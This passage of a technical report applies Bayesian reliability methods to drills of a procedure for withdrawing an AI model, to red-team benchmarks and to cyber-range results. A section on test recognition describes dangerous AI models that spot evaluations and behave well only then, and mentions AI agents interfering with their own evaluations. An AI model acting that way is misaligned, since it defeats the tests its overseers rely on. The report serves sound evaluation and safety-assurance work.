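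A withdrawal procedure that depends on people answering a page cannot be fault-free. The script that shuts down the servers might be fault-free for a fixed list of servers, and at that branch of the tree the developer could enter a belief that it is. A single drill in which the script misses a server would disprove that belief.

### Worst-case predictions of a clean run

A manager may care less about X than about whether the next few orders will succeed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out the lowest probability of a run of any length without failures, given beliefs about any number of ranges for X and a record that may include failures.

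The least favourable prior depends on the question. For the developer with six passes and a 70% belief that X ≤ 0.01, the chance that the next four orders all succeed is at least 89.6%. The prior that gives this minimum now places the remaining 30% of belief at about X = 0.14, instead of just above 0.1. A much higher value would be implausible after six passes, and a lower one would make a failure in the next four orders less likely.

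Salako and Muhammad also measured how much the shape of a familiar prior can affect the number of tests required. Starting from the uniform prior, a program needs 4,602 failure-free demands to reach 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of X, and took the worst case over every prior that shares them. This raised the requirement to 46,861. The difference of about 42,000 tests came from the rest of the curve, which few assessors would think to defend. With between one and nine failures on record, the worst-case requirement was five to seven times the uniform-prior one.

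Once a failure has occurred, beliefs about only two ranges give a worst-case probability of zero, however many successes follow. The assessor needs beliefs about at least three ranges, and evidence that the software is probably very reliable but not perfect. Some find the zero absurd, but Salako and Muhammad reply that the result can be only as favourable as the stated beliefs allow. They also stress that the stated probabilities, not the worst-case priors, represent what the assessor believes. As the assessor states more probabilities, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

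### Recording the prior before the drills

A developer that chooses its prior after six clean drills can pick any figure from 52% to 93%. It should therefore write the prior down before the drills and give a dated copy to someone outside the team.

The entry for the withdrawal procedure might state that the prior is Beta(0.5, 9.5) for version 7, that it comes from a named edition of the fault tree and a named credential inspection, and that no drill result went into either. Recording the absence of drill results prevents the developer from counting a drill twice. If the prior is a partial belief, the entry should give the probability, the range of X and the reason for both, along with any kinds of curve the developer has ruled out. If the prior comes from experts, the entry should give each expert's answer as well as the average.

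When a prior comes from data, the record should let an outsider reconstruct it. Ergun and colleagues released the counts and code needed to reproduce their fitted prior exactly. If a company cannot publish its drill results, it can give them to a reviewer.

The entry should also state what the prior predicts. Beta(0.5, 9.5) gives a 78% chance that the next six drills will all pass, against 23% for the Jeffreys prior and 14% for the uniform. Recording these figures in advance makes them forecasts that the drills can test. Two late withdrawals in the first three drills would be a reason to re-examine the fault tree, not just to update its estimate.

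Finally, the developer should name one or two alternative priors and commit to reporting the result under each. If it later finds an error in the tree, it can correct the prior, but it should publish both the old and new results and explain the change.

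## Running exercises and working out what a pass is worth

Once the developer has recorded its prior, it can start holding drills. The calculations so far have treated every drill as a fair sample of real orders, but drills are often easier. Staff may know the date, the best engineer may have swapped onto the shift, or the order may cover one data centre instead of thirty.

### How often a weak procedure would pass

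In the earlier two-hypothesis example, a sound procedure passed 95% of drills and a weak one 60%. Suppose those figures hold for surprise drills, but a week's notice lets the weak procedure pass 85% of the time, because somebody checks the credentials and warns the deputy to stay near a phone. Six passes then have very different values:

| Drills | Sound procedure passes | Weak procedure passes | Six passes multiply the odds on "sound" by | Probability of "sound", from even odds |
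|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 95% | 60% | 15.8 | 94% |
| Announced | 95% | 85% | 1.9 | 66% |

The developer would need 25 announced passes to match six surprise ones, which is more than six years of quarterly drills.

Announced drills are a cheap way to find faults. Passing one adds little confidence because it is easy, but failing one can be very informative. If advance notice also raises the sound procedure's pass rate to 99%, one failed announced drill divides the odds that the procedure is sound by 15, compared with 8 for a failed surprise drill.

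Often nobody knows whether staff knew about the drills in advance. If the developer thinks it equally likely that they knew about none of the six drills or all of them, the weak procedure's chance of six passes is the average of 0.60^6 and 0.85^6, or 0.21, compared with 0.74 for the sound procedure. Six passes then multiply the odds that the procedure is sound by only 3.5, raising the probability from 50% to 78%.

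The beta-binomial rule needs the same correction. In this example, notice cuts the weak procedure's failure rate from 40% to 15%, three-eighths of its former value. If notice reduces the failure rate by the same proportion whatever the value of X, the probability of six passes is (1 − 0.375X)^6 instead of (1 − X)^6. Starting from the fault-tree prior, the developer is then 88% confident that X is at most 0.1, instead of 93%, and misses its target. Starting from the uniform prior, it is 24% confident instead of 52%.

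### Kaur's analysis of red-team results

Kaur applies this reasoning to red-team tests of AI models. The central idea is the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk within a fixed testing budget. In a benchmark, testers put a fixed set of harmful prompts to the AI model, and the result most favourable to the developer is usually a clean run with no harmful answers. Let p_u be the share of prompts that would draw a harmful answer if the risk is elevated, and p_s the smaller share if it is acceptable. For a clean run of n prompts,

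likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Kaur puts elevated risk on top, so a ratio below 1 favours safety and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence at all.

AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark, has 520 prompts. If elevated risk means one harmful answer in 1,000 prompts and acceptable risk means half that rate, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who started from even odds would be only 56% confident afterwards that the risk is acceptable. The same 520 prompts are much better evidence about commoner harms. In the table, which converts Kaur's results into factors, the acceptable rate is always half the elevated one:

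| Harm rate if risk is elevated | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 in favour of "acceptable" | 6.8 in favour of "acceptable" |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 in favour of "acceptable" | 1.8 in favour of "acceptable" |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 in favour of "acceptable" | 1.5 in favour of "elevated" |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 in favour of "acceptable" | 1.9 in favour of "elevated" |

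In the top row, a single harmful answer still favours "acceptable", because testers should expect about five if the risk is elevated and between two and three if it is not.

Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common harms but nearly useless for certifying that rare ones are absent. Even a clean run of 100,000 prompts shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

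A test that better distinguishes unsafe AI models from acceptable ones can provide far more evidence than a longer test. For red-teamers who adapt their attack as they go, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the chances that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. Suppose those chances are 90% and 10%. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 9, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the rate of 1 in 1,000. If the chances are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns shift the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If the chances are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence, however skilled the attackers are. Kaur invented these rates to illustrate the formula.

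Using n as the exponent is valid only if the trials are independent. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Benchmark prompts written from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together, so they count as fewer trials than there are prompts.

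Kaur recommends estimating how often a test would catch an unsafe AI model by using a positive control, which means running the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often build such models but seldom report the results. Estimating how often the test would flag an acceptable model is even harder. If there is no good estimate, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, because this understates the value of a clean result rather than overstates it.

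The withdrawal developer can build a positive control too. It could secretly disable a credential and then announce a drill for the following week. If staff find and repair the credential in time, the drill will pass, even though the developer might have been late in carrying out a real order received in the days before it. Several such trials would show how often advance notice leads staff to fix a fault before the drill can detect it. These trials should not count towards X, because the developer caused the fault.

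### When the AI model recognises the test

A positive control can mislead if the AI model being assessed recognises tests and the reference model does not. Kaur notes that a clean result is then weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Suppose half of all dangerous AI models would recognise every campaign and behave well throughout, and the other half would recognise none. With the 90% and 10% success rates from before, a dangerous model survives one campaign with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and an acceptable one with probability 0.9. One failed campaign therefore multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 1.6 instead of 9, and five together multiply them by only 1.2. Almost all the dangerous models that survive five campaigns are ones that recognise tests, and more campaigns of the same kind cannot expose them. A perfect record then becomes slightly suspicious, because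 an acceptable model would be expected to slip in one campaign out of ten.

AI systems interfered with their own evaluations in 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes several incidents across the sector in which agents acted during tests in ways their operators had not intended. A withdrawal drill is less exposed to this problem if people carry it out. If an AI agent runs the shutdown script or keeps the log, the developer needs a separate record that the agent cannot alter.

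### The Y-12 tests

People can also recognise a test, or learn about it beforehand. The best-documented case is the flawed exercise at the US Department of Energy (DOE) weapons plant Y-12, which the DOE Office of Inspector General describes in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004).

Live tests of the guards at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and staged only some of them to check the simulations. On 26 June 2003 it staged four, and the guards won them all, although the simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site manager suspected that someone had compromised the test, began an inquiry and then asked the inspector general for help.

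The inspectors found that two guards due to take part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. The inspectors watched the simulations themselves and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. The order of the targets was also supposed to be secret, but word of it spread among the lower ranks after the first attack. The inspectors concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

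An illustrative calculation shows how the four wins and the later discovery should change an assessor's beliefs. Suppose that before the test the assessor gives a 70% probability that the simulations are right and the test is fair, 20% that the simulations underestimate the guards and the test is fair, and 10% that the test has leaked. If the simulations are right and the test is fair, assume the guards have a 10% chance of winning in each of the two attacks they are predicted to lose and a 90% chance in each of the other two. Their chance of winning all four is then 0.1² × 0.9², or about 0.8%. Under either of the other explanations, assume they have a 90% chance in every attack, which gives them about a 66% chance of winning all four. Suppose also that an inquiry would discover that guards had watched the simulations in 80% of leaked tests and 5% of fair ones.

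| Explanation | Before the test | After four wins | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations right, test fair | 70% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Simulations wrong, test fair | 20% | 65% | 11% |
| Test leaked | 10% | 32% | 88% |

The wins nearly rule out the first explanation, but they are equally likely under the other two, so it takes the discovery to tell those apart. The site wanted to know whether the guards were better than the simulations predicted. A leaked test provides no information about this, so in that case the probability stays at its original 22% (20 parts out of 90). Overall, the probability that the guards were better rises from 22% to 72% after the four wins, then falls to 31% after the discovery.

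The probability of a leak depends on how unusual it was for guards to view the scenarios before a test. The site manager said that guards had taken part in computer simulations for years, but he saw a problem with them watching a test's own scenarios the day before. If 40% of fair tests had involved similar viewing, the probability of a leak would be 49% instead of 88%.

Without the simulations' prediction, four wins out of four would have looked like an ordinary success. The developer in the withdrawal example should therefore investigate a surprisingly good drill as carefully as a failed one. If its simulation predicts 50 minutes and the drill takes 18, the simulation may be wrong, or someone may have prepared the shutdown commands that morning.

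The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and had replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones. They also said six or seven extra armed guards had sometimes waited on stand-by. To disable the sensors that register simulated gunshots, some guards had inserted the batteries backwards or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

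The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to confirm it. Two employees whom witnesses had named denied passing on secret information. They said that training and tests both concentrated on the site's most vulnerable areas, so a guard might wrongly infer a leak. If the testimony is right, many years of passes are much weaker evidence than they seemed, and nobody can say exactly which passes are affected.

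### One failure in 65 nuclear exercises

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a much larger record of such exercises. Mock attackers try to reach a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss could lead to a radiation release, and simulate destroying all of it before the guards can stop them. In 2013 they succeeded once in 23 inspections, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. An inspection normally has three exercises, which would make 69. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear inSecurity*, subtracts two with indeterminate results and two that were cancelled, leaving one failure by the guards in 65 exercises.

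With the uniform prior, that record gives Beta(2, 65), which has an average failure rate of 3% and a 95% probability that the rate is below 7%. But this calculation treats 23 sites as one system. If a plant has passed all three of its exercises, its own record is only three passes, and the industry average is useful for assessing that plant mainly as a source for a prior.

The record also comes from guards who knew that an exercise was coming. Lochbaum says that plants get more than a month's notice of the date and time. The NRC says this is for practical reasons, because the plant needs one set of guards for the exercise, another to protect the real reactor, and people to control and monitor the exercise. The notice covers the date but not the attack, which inspectors design to probe the plant's weaknesses. This gives away much less than showing the guards the attack in advance, but it lets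 a plant rest and rehearse its team. The one failure in 65 is therefore better evidence about a prepared force than about an ordinary night shift.

A low failure rate could mean that the plants are good or that the exercises are easy. Older results help a little in telling which. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 (47%) failed, even though their owners had strengthened security in advance, so those exercises could clearly expose weak plants. Lyman, a critic of the NRC who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, accepts that security has improved significantly since then but estimates that 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year. His figures count plants and Lochbaum's one in 65 counts exercises, so they cannot be compared directly.

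The NRC's report for 2025 lists 33 exercises. The defence was effective in 30, ineffective in two and marginal in one. That is a failure rate of 6%, or 9% if the marginal result counts as a failure. This is weak evidence that defences have got worse since 2013, because plants with a constant 3% failure rate would have two or more failures in 33 exercises about a quarter of the time.

After its 2026–2028 inspection cycle, the NRC plans to stop running its own exercises and instead observe a single one that each plant conducts itself. Lyman objects that this gives plants too many opportunities to influence the exercise in their favour. Suppose a strong plant passes 98% of exercises under either system, while a weak one passes 50% of the regulator's and 90% of its own. A pass would multiply the odds that the plant is strong by 1.96 in the regulator's exercise but by only 1.09 in the plant's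 own. The NRC could limit this loss of evidence by keeping control of the scenarios and the scoring.

### The Zero Energy cyber range

A test can also be unrepresentative because it leaves out part of the defence. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which AI models practise attacks. The network belongs to a fictional research company, has strong security controls and contains no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one further run cut short by an unrelated infrastructure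 fault.

This is strong evidence under the test conditions. With a uniform prior, twelve successes in twelve attempts give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 79% of the time. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, so the range can also be used to distinguish a more capable attacker from a less capable one.

A setup error limits what the result shows about an attack from outside. As Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains, a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They had no login credentials, but they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. If GPT-6.2 Astra could break into those machines every time, its chance of success from outside would be about 93%, the average of the distribution after 12 successes.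 If it could do so half the time, the chance would be about 46%. The 12 successes are equally probable in both cases, so they give no evidence about which is right. AISI plans to test attacks from both inside and outside the network in the next version.

The network also had no security team, human or AI, responding to alerts, only automated protection software. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, which might have given a good team time to step in. The 23 successes would have happened whether or not such a team could have stopped them, so their likelihood ratio on that question is 1. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

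Other conditions also favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects credentials, and the systems lacked recent security updates. But the results may understate the danger. AISI thought that larger budgets or a human guide could help the models do better, and Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A company that relies on a hardened network alone should become much less confident after reading this report, but one with a fast response team has learned less about its overall defence and needs an exercise that includes the team.

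Unsuccessful runs can be equally hard to interpret. In an earlier evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a range built to test attacks on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the result did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. If a withdrawal drill fails because nobody answers the page, that counts as one failure of the whole procedure but gives no information about the shutdown script. The developer can continue from the next step to test the script, as long as it does not count the rest of the drill as a second trial.

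### Designing the drills

The usual advice is to make exercises as realistic as possible. Jackson and McKay (2011), in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, agree that a realistic exercise is the easiest to relate to a real emergency, but they also see uses for cheaper and less realistic ones, provided nobody draws conclusions about failures that the exercise could not have revealed. For the withdrawal procedure, their distinctions might work out as follows:

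| Exercise | What the developer can learn | How to use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise withdrawal at a random hour | Whether the whole procedure works, and how fast | Count it as one trial of X |
| Announced withdrawal | Whether it works when staff have prepared | Count it with a correction for notice |
| Withdrawal with a deliberately disabled credential | How staff adapt, and how many minutes they lose | Update the model's delay for that fault |
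| Withdrawal under extreme load | Which part gives way first | Look for faults; count it only if the claim covers that load |
| Test of the shutdown script alone | How often the script misses servers | Update that branch of the fault tree |
| Discussion around a table | Gaps in the plan or in people's authority | Revise the plan |

Deliberately causing a fault provides no evidence of how often it occurs on its own. A tabletop exercise can miss even basic problems. Its organisers usually give everyone clear information, whereas real reports are often confused, so the exercise doesn't test how people decide when the reports are wrong.

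Only the first row of the table describes an undistorted trial of X. To keep the sample fair, the developer should draw the whole year's dates and times at random and have someone outside the operations team hold the list.

Some people have to know about a drill in advance, such as a safety observer who can stop it. The DOE calls them "trusted agents", and a second incident at Y-12 shows how easily this can fail. In August 2012 an inspector found a copy of the next day's security knowledge test in a guard official's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced the leak to an encrypted email that asked trusted agents to comment on the test. One of them forwarded the email to a manager at the guard company who was not a trusted agent. Officers then passed the test on, with the answers, to many of the people it was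 meant to assess. They said they had taken it for a training aid, but the investigators did not find this credible. The department rewrote the test and later began using emails that recipients could not forward.

The withdrawal developer can take simpler precautions. It can name the few people who may know about the drill, have them sign for the information, and tell them only what they need to know. None of them should take part, and nobody whose bonus depends on the result should design the drill. At Y-12 in 2003, the guard company helped plan the tests that its own staff took, and its fee depended partly on performance. The developer can also copy the company's remedy for stand-by guards, which was to record where everyone was at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions. For a withdrawal drill, that means using whoever is on the roster when the order arrives, including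 any trainees.

A fully realistic drill would cut off real users. The developer could instead run the drill on a copy of the AI model that serves test traffic on the same kinds of servers. This would test the paging, credentials and script, but not whether staff would hesitate to take down a popular product. Occasionally withdrawing the model from real users, at a time nobody expects, would show how much that hesitation matters. Until then, the developer should either lower its confidence in the claim or exclude hesitation from the claim and cover it separately.

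Red-teamers similarly struggle to make their prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Most of those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how far the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

### Scoring near misses and aborted runs

A withdrawal that takes 59 minutes counts as a pass, but the developer should also record the time. Suppose six drills take 52, 55, 58, 49, 57 and 59 minutes. Updating the fault-tree prior on six passes gives a 3% chance that the next drill fails. But the times average 55 minutes with a standard deviation of 3.8. If they follow a normal distribution, the next drill has about a 14% chance of exceeding the one-hour limit. Counting only passes would miss that the procedure has almost no margin. The developer should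 then use the times to correct its simulation and reconsider the prior, without counting the same drills twice.

The NRC has a separate category for near misses. An exercise is marginal if the attackers simulate destroying part of a target set but the guards stop them before they complete it. For withdrawal, a drill might be marginal if it takes more than 50 minutes or succeeds only because someone departed from the procedure. It would still count as a pass in the beta-binomial rule, but the developer would report it separately and investigate it like a failure.

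Aborted runs are more likely to distort the calculation, because people are more likely to stop a drill that is going badly. The developer can leave a drill out only if the reason for stopping it had nothing to do with how the procedure was performing, such as a storm that closed the office before the order went out. A drill stopped after 50 minutes because customers complained has to be counted, normally as a failure if the AI model was still answering.

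In the 2013 nuclear record, the two indeterminate exercises resulted from mistakes by the people controlling them, and the two cancellations from bad weather and limits on working hours. Leaving these out seems reasonable, but if both indeterminate exercises had been failures, the failure rate would be three in 67, or 4.5%, instead of 1.5%. The effect is larger with fewer drills. If the withdrawal developer starts eight drills, passes six and aborts two, its confidence under the fault-tree prior is 93% if it leaves out the aborted drills and 36% if it counts both as failures. It should report both figures and the number of drills it started.

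Scorers of red-team tests also have to decide what counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies use "attack success rate" for different quantities. Some studies try each attack once, while others try it many times and keep the best result. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts, so the two methods can give very different rates for the same AI model. The paper also distinguishes the intended standard of harm from the judge, often another AI model, that applies it imperfectly. Evaluators should therefore fix the standard, the number of attempts and the judge before the test starts, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

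The counts of failures and trials must also use the same unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

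## Pooling evidence that is not independent

The withdrawal developer now has a fault tree, a clean inspection and six passed drills. Multiplying their likelihood ratios treats each one as new information, which overstates the evidence if two of them partly repeat the same information.

### When likelihood ratios can be multiplied

For two pieces of evidence, the exact rule is

joint likelihood ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

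The last term compares the probability of the second result under each hypothesis, given the first result. It equals the second result's ordinary likelihood ratio if the two results are conditionally independent, meaning that the first doesn't help predict the second either among sound procedures or among weak ones. The results will still be correlated overall, because a sound procedure tends to pass both inspections and drills. Multiplying the ratios accounts for that correlation, but not for any other, such as one caused by the same engineer preparing the procedure for both.

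The hypotheses also have to be specific enough to make the results independent. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, point out that two results can be independent given the exact value of X, but not given only that X is above some bound. In the withdrawal drills, under the uniform prior, procedures with X ≤ 0.1 pass a drill 95% of the time on average, and the rest pass 45% of the time, so one pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Multiplying the ratios for six passes raises the developer's confidence that X ≤ 0.1 from 10% to 91%, but the correct figure is 52%.

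The error arises because "X above 0.1" covers both procedures that nearly always fail and procedures that fail one time in eight. The first few passes rule out most of those that nearly always fail. The remaining procedures pass fairly often, so each further pass is weaker evidence against "X above 0.1". The beta-binomial rule avoids the error by updating the probability of each value of X separately.

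### Two inspections with one checklist

The first clean inspection lowered the chance of a bad credential from 3% to 0.9%, assuming the inspector finds 70% of such faults. Suppose a second, equally good inspector also finds nothing. If the second inspector would catch 70% of the faults the first one missed, the chance falls to 0.3%.

But both inspectors may have used a checklist that omits permission to stop a server. In the extreme case, the second inspector would miss every fault the first missed. A second clean result is then certain after the first, whether or not a credential is bad, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 0.9%.

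Most pairs of inspectors fall between full independence and complete overlap. The developer can measure the overlap by planting faulty credentials and checking what share of the first inspector's misses the second inspector catches. If the share is 40%, a second clean inspection has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and lowers the chance of a fault to 0.6%. A script that logs in with each credential and tries to stop a test server would probably add more evidence than another person using the same checklist.

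### Six drills with one crew

If the same engineers ran all six drills, each on a quiet weekday morning, the results will tend to agree because the same people were on shift. Six passes are therefore weaker evidence about how other crews would handle orders at other hours.

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. Their design-effect formula converts n correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

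effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two drills. With six drills and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of drills is 6/2.5, or 2.4. Entering 2.4 passes into the beta-binomial rule is only an approximation, because the formula describes the precision of an average.

More drills with the same crew would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of drills can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so a developer who started from the uniform prior could drill this crew every week for years without getting past 37% confidence. Using different crews would help much more. If three crews ran two drills each, and results were independent between crews, the six drills would count as 6/1.3, or about 4.6, independent drills.

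The developer can't estimate the correlation from six passes, because it needs some failures to see whether they cluster. Completion times can hint at the correlation. If one crew is always ten minutes faster than another, the choice of crew clearly affects performance.

### Drills counted twice

A developer can also use the same drills twice without noticing. It tunes its simulation until the predictions match the six drills, sets its prior from the tuned simulation, and then updates that prior on the same six drills. If the tuning had already moved the prior as far as six passes should, the developer has in effect entered twelve:

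| Treatment of the six passes | Confidence from the uniform prior | Confidence from the fault-tree prior |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, counted once | 52% | 93% |
| Correlation of 0.3, worth about 2.4 drills | 30% | 88% |
| Counted twice | 75% | 97% |

Under the fault-tree prior, the change from 93% to 97% cuts the stated chance that the claim is false by more than half, from 7% to 3%, even though nobody has held another drill. In the earlier example with a sound and a weak procedure, counting six surprise passes twice squares their likelihood ratio, raising it from 15.8 to about 250.

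Double counting is harder to spot when drill results also influence people's judgments. An engineer who watched the drills may supply an expert prior, or an inspector may rate the procedure "in good order" after reading the drill logs. To avoid double counting, the developer can use some drills to tune the simulation and count only the others as evidence about X. It can also update the simulation's settings and X in one joint calculation that includes each drill once.

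### Salako and Zhao on doubting independence

The design-effect formula requires a value for the correlation, which is often unknown. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao work out what an assessor can still claim after merely admitting some doubt about independence.

One model of test failures has two unknowns: X, the chance that any one test fails, and λ, the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals X, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters and so do passes. At λ = 1, every test repeats the first result, so a thousand passes provide no more evidence than one.

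This model gives a check on the figure of 2.4 drills. If neighbouring drills have a correlation of 0.3, a developer who starts from the uniform prior reaches 42% confidence after six passes, compared with 30% in the table. The model's result is higher because the correlation fades between drills that are further apart, while the design-effect formula keeps it at 0.3 for every pair. The model is therefore suitable when a fault lasts for a few months, whereas the formula is suitable when the crew never changes.

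Salako and Zhao assume that the assessor has a complete prior for X and can state the probability that the tests are positively correlated and the probability that they are negatively correlated. The assessor need not say how strong the correlation might be. They prove a formula for the lowest confidence in a bound on X that those beliefs allow after n tests without a failure. The least favourable prior assigns perfect positive correlation to systems just worse than the bound, because these can then pass a long series of tests almost as easily as a single one. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the formula gives the ordinary Bayesian answer.

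One example uses a bound of 1 in 10,000, the target for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, and assigns a 5% probability each to positive and negative correlation between test results. Early in testing, this doubt about independence makes little difference, and the more confident the assessor was beforehand, the longer this lasts. Negative correlation hardly matters at any stage, because a system whose failures and passes tend to alternate is unlikely to produce a long run without failures. With possible positive correlation, the conservative confidence in the bound rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, however small the initial doubt was.

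The same thing happens to the developer's earlier conservative calculation, which started from a 70% belief that X is at most 0.01. Adding a 5% probability of positive correlation gives these results:

| Passed drills | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 81% | 79% |
| 15 | 91% | 86% |
| 38 | 99% | 91% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 43% |

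Doubt about whether the drills are independent lowers confidence by two points after six drills. Reaching 90% takes 28 drills instead of 15, and confidence declines after 38 because such a long run of passes starts to suggest that the drills are repeating one result. A procedure that fails on one order in a hundred has only a 5% chance of passing 300 independent drills. If the first result always repeats, a procedure can have a failure probability X just above 0.1 and still pass all 300 with probability 0.9.

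No developer will hold 300 withdrawal drills, but a team testing a misuse filter can send 300 prompts from one template in minutes.

The fall towards zero depends on the assessor having no lower limit for X. Salako and Zhao show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that clean tests cannot undermine a belief that the system is completely free of faults. If the developer's 70% belief were that the system has no faults, its confidence would keep rising and level off at 94%. They also find that a long record with a few isolated failures can justify more confidence than one with no failures, because a failure with passes on either side is evidence that results do not simply repeat. The developer can get this evidence without waiting for a real failure, by planting a fault and confirming that the drill fails.

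### Two-legged arguments

Engineers often support one claim with two different arguments, called legs, hoping that one will still support the claim if the other turns out to be wrong. Littlewood and Wright examined an idealised case where the claim is that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One leg is a series of tests with no failures, usually 4,602 tests in their examples. The other is a formal verification that the program meets its specification.

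The testing and verification legs share a weak point, the specification. Testers need an oracle, a way of telling right outputs from wrong ones, and they usually derive it from the specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst case for both legs: a wrong oracle passes every test, and every program passes verification against a wrong specification.

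In one calculation, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The two legs together leave a 0.02% doubt about the claim if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and a 9.8% doubt if the oracle is always wrong then. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the belief about how the two errors are correlated.

In the paper's most encouraging example, the doubt is 12% after either leg alone and 4.5% after both. Multiplying the two doubts, as though the legs were independent, would have given 1.4%. Even 4.5% is optimistic, because the inputs make the oracle more likely to be right when the specification is wrong (71%) than when it is right (38%), the opposite of what one would expect. Reversing that association, while keeping the same overall chance of each being right, raises the doubt after both legs to about 9%. In another example,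 where the association runs in the expected direction, testing alone leaves a doubt of 7.4%, and adding verification lowers it only to 6.2%.

A favourable second leg can even reduce confidence, as in this example with 10,006 tests:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| Tests all passed | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Testing and verification each reduce doubt when used alone, but adding the verification to the tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. The assessor in this example thinks a program that has passed the tests has only about a 1% chance of also passing verification if the specification is right, but is certain to pass if the specification is wrong. A pass therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, which makes the 10,006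 passed tests worthless as evidence.

Littlewood and Wright found these inputs by numerical search and accept that some look unlike the beliefs of real experts, especially the initial near certainty that the specification is right. They take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. They could not find the reverse case, in which each leg raises confidence by itself but adding the tests to the verification lowers it. They proved that adding passed tests to a successful verification cannot lower confidence in the stronger claim that the program never fails.

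The example is useful because real assessments also have shared weak points. Suppose the withdrawal developer keeps one list of the places where its AI model runs. The inspector checks the credentials on that list, and the drill observer sends test requests to the addresses on it. If the list omits an address, every inspection and drill can succeed while the AI model keeps responding there. A 5% chance of such an omission caps the developer's confidence at 95%, however many drills it holds, and reduces the 93% from the fault-tree prior to 88%. Checking the list against the cloud partners' bills would do more to support the claim than another drill would.

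### Passing confidence up a safety case

A safety case has claims at several levels, and someone has to decide how doubts about the lowest claims affect the top one. In their 2025 study of cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues tried this for the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three lower claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and they take the system offline within one day of finding that its main safety claim no longer holds.

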